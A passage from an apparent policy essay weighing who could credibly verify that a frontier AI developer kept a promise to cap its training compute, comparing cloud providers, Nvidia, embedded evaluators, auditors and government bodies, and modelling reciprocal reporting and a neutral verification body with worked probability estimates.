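Embedded evaluators get much of their information from staff, so they depend on staff feeling free to talk. CNBC reported that OpenAI fired three employees in October. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

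Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. An outsider can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the two shared and what the rules allowed. Fair or not, the dismissals could make A's engineers think they might be fired for mentioning an unlisted cluster, and then the evaluator probably won't hear about it.

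A and B could reduce this problem by agreeing, before the quarter begins, on what staff may tell evaluators and that neither company may punish them for it. P's power and billing records have the advantage of not depending on whether A's employees feel safe talking to evaluators.

### Six possible witnesses

| Witness | Access | Independence | Skill | Coverage | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
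| Hyperscaler | Billing, power and network records | Poor; often A's rival, shareholder or both | High for hardware | Its own sites | Depends on a firewall, since its own laboratory competes with A |
| Specialist cloud, such as Oracle or CoreWeave | Similar records, though fewer for bare-metal machines | No frontier laboratory, but may depend heavily on one customer | High for hardware | Its own sites | No laboratory of its own to benefit from a leak |
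| Nvidia | Deliveries and chip keys, but not normally customers' usage | Sells to most developers and earns more when they expand | Very high for its own chips | Its own chips wherever they are, but no TPUs or Trainium | Learns many developers' buying plans |
| Embedded evaluator | A's staff, tools and job logs | Depends on who pays and on A's continued permission | High for AI models, but few people have it | Whatever A opens to it | Binding agreements, but may also work for A's rivals |
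| Accounting firm | Whatever the contract opens | Good if neither A nor P chooses it | High for records, lower for AI | Listed sites and accounts | Established professional duties |
| Government body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Few commercial ties, but exposed to politics | Would have to recruit or hire specialists | Every supplier in its territory | Legal secrecy, though other agencies may want the data |

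More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a useful test of independence in September, though they wrote it for embedded evaluators rather than cloud companies. Their minimum conditions, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier developers don't own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's payment doesn't depend on what it finds.

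Amazon would fail this test badly as a witness about Anthropic, especially because its shares in Anthropic are much like a payment that depends on the result. Oracle meets the first condition but fails the second because of its huge contract with OpenAI. An honest report that stopped OpenAI's training could hurt Oracle more than a similar report on Anthropic would hurt Amazon, which is larger and more diversified.

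**Nvidia** has no obvious favourite among the developers, but it may influence who gets to rent its chips. Under a programme it introduced in July 2026, it promises data-centre operators a minimum income, usually for about six years, and takes a share of the rent above that minimum. These commitments had reached $36 billion by 26 July. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia told some cloud companies in the programme to rent its chips only to customers it had approved. Some of those companies reportedly objected.

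Nvidia denied the *Journal*'s claim that it had paused some of these deals. In its statement to Tom's Hardware, it said the programme is still in place but didn't address the claim about approving customers. The report doesn't name the companies, so it doesn't show that Nvidia has any such control over Oracle or CoreWeave.

The programme gives Nvidia an interest in busy data centres even if the claim about customers is wrong. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a new data centre in which Nvidia guarantees income on 30% of the capacity. Nvidia takes a share of the extra revenue if the operator rents out 80%, but must cover the shortfall if it rents out only 20%. If A were the main tenant and stopped renting after an honest report, Nvidia could go from collecting money to paying it. Nvidia would therefore have a reason to want A cleared, as a shareholder would.

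An evaluator such as Accenture can also have awkward ties to a developer. Anthropic chose the consulting company as an embedded evaluator and pays for its work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says funding for evaluators' work should eventually come from pooled or government sources. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed rules would require each developer to have at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop developers from shopping for the most lenient one. Anthropic's payments to Accenture seem to conflict with that standard, unless fees don't count as financial ties.

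METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The researchers' reported conditions wouldn't disqualify METR over these ties, but OpenAI might still object if METR were its only source of information about Anthropic.

**A government body** could compel P, A and their other suppliers to hand over records, and punish them for lying, which would give it much better coverage than a private witness. But Irwin reports that many people working on AI auditing in the United States think government would be too slow and that politics would interfere with its staffing and funding. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the checking until there are enough private auditors.

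State schemes would help B only partly. Illinois passed a law in July that has auditors check whether companies keep their own promises, but a promise to B might not count. A Massachusetts bill would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Fist and colleagues also warn against new regulators that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

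### If providers report on one another's customers

Two hypothetical arrangements could use P's records without requiring B to trust P alone. In the first, A rents from P, and B rents from Q, another hyperscaler. P reports to Q's side on A, and Q reports to P's side on B. Each provider has invested in its own customer, so each wants honest information about the other's customer.

This could encourage honesty if the providers expect to keep exchanging reports. Suppose that each quarter of honest reports on B is worth 1 unit to P, and that P values each later quarter 5% less than the one before. The future reports are then worth 19 units in total. If hiding a violation by A would gain P 5 units but end the exchange if Q found out, P should compare that gain with its expected loss:

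- With a 50% chance of discovery, P expects to lose 9.5 units, so honesty pays.
- With a 10% chance, P expects to lose only 1.9 units, so hiding the violation pays.

P should be honest whenever the chance of discovery is above about 26%, but the exchange does little to raise that chance. Q has records of B's chips, not A's. Even if A also rented from Q, Q would see a different set of machines. B might suspect a violation if A released a surprisingly capable model, but A could have achieved that with better methods instead of a larger run.

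Mutual exposure can also lead to **retaliation**. In the earlier illustration, an honest provider's records wrongly suggested a violation in 3% of the quarters when its customer complied. With two providers each reporting four times a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%

If Q answered every accusation against B with one against A, the arrangement would break down about one year in five even if both developers kept their promises. A provider could also retaliate without writing a report, for instance by delivering chips late to a developer on the other side. P and Q could avoid some of this by having someone independent check each alarm before either developer hears about it.

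The opposite danger is **shared silence**. If A and B both cheat, P and Q each know something damaging about their own customer. Each could protect the value of its shares by keeping quiet as long as the other does. A third developer that had kept its promise would lose the most. It may not be rare for both to cheat, since a developer that suspects its rival of cheating has more reason to cheat too.

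P and Q would find this harder to arrange if both had to submit sealed reports at the same time, because neither could see the other's report first. They could still make a private deal beforehand, but it would be riskier if former employees could expose it or an outsider had its own evidence about either developer.

Providers with similar interests are poor checks on one another. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own large stakes in it, so Google would gain little by exposing an Amazon report that was lenient toward Anthropic. Reciprocal reporting works best when the providers have opposing interests, but those providers are also the most likely to retaliate.

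### If only a neutral body speaks to B

In the second arrangement, every provider and the evaluators embedded at A send their records on A to a neutral body. The body tells B only whether A kept its promise. P never speaks to B about A and doesn't see what Q has submitted.

The body could resolve cases that no single witness can. Suppose A rents 100,000 H100s from P and another 100,000 from Q, and each cluster averages 35% of its 16-bit peak. Each provider can truthfully report about 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP, well below the limit. The body adds these to get 5.4×10²⁶, so it can't clear A from the totals alone. It then asks the evaluators for A's job logs. If these show that the clusters trained unrelated models and never shared weights, the body can tell B that A complied. Neither P nor Q has to learn how much A rents from the other.

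The evaluators would also protect B against a dishonest P. In the earlier example, B began with a 10% suspicion of A, and P hid 30% of the violations it detected. A clean report from P left a 3.7% chance that A had cheated. If the evaluators independently find 60% of violations and never raise a false alarm, clean findings from both leave:

0.10 × 0.335 × 0.40 ÷ (0.10 × 0.335 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.97) ≈ 1.5%

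Here 0.335 is the chance that P issues a clean report when A has cheated, and 0.40 is the chance that the evaluators miss the violation. The result is below the 2% that B was willing to accept, even though neither witness is very reliable. The evaluators would need to find only about 47% of violations to meet that limit.

This assumes P and the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If the evaluators take their list of clusters from P, they will miss whatever P leaves out, and their agreement with P will be no further evidence that the list is complete. The body should therefore have the evaluators build their own list from A's payments and staff interviews before they see P's.

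Retaliation is harder because the providers report separately and the body checks an alarm before B hears of it. Silence is also harder to hide, because if P sends nothing, the body can't clear A, and B learns that the evidence was inconclusive. The agreement would have to specify what happens next. For example, it might let B resume larger runs after two inconclusive quarters in a row, so that A couldn't stall forever by blaming its supplier.

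The body would hold the computing records of several rivals, which would make it an attractive target for spies. It would also need money that no single company could withdraw. Anthropic's idea of pooled funding could work if every developer and provider paid a fixed share for several years and no company could choose or dismiss the body's staff. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Small developers would have the same concern about a body run by the largest ones.

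When a developer supplies its own computing, as Google does, fewer outside parties can vouch for its training. To check Google's training, the body would have to rely on site visits, Google's electricity suppliers and evaluators inside the company. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to let Google's cloud division report on it until Google had itself admitted evaluators.
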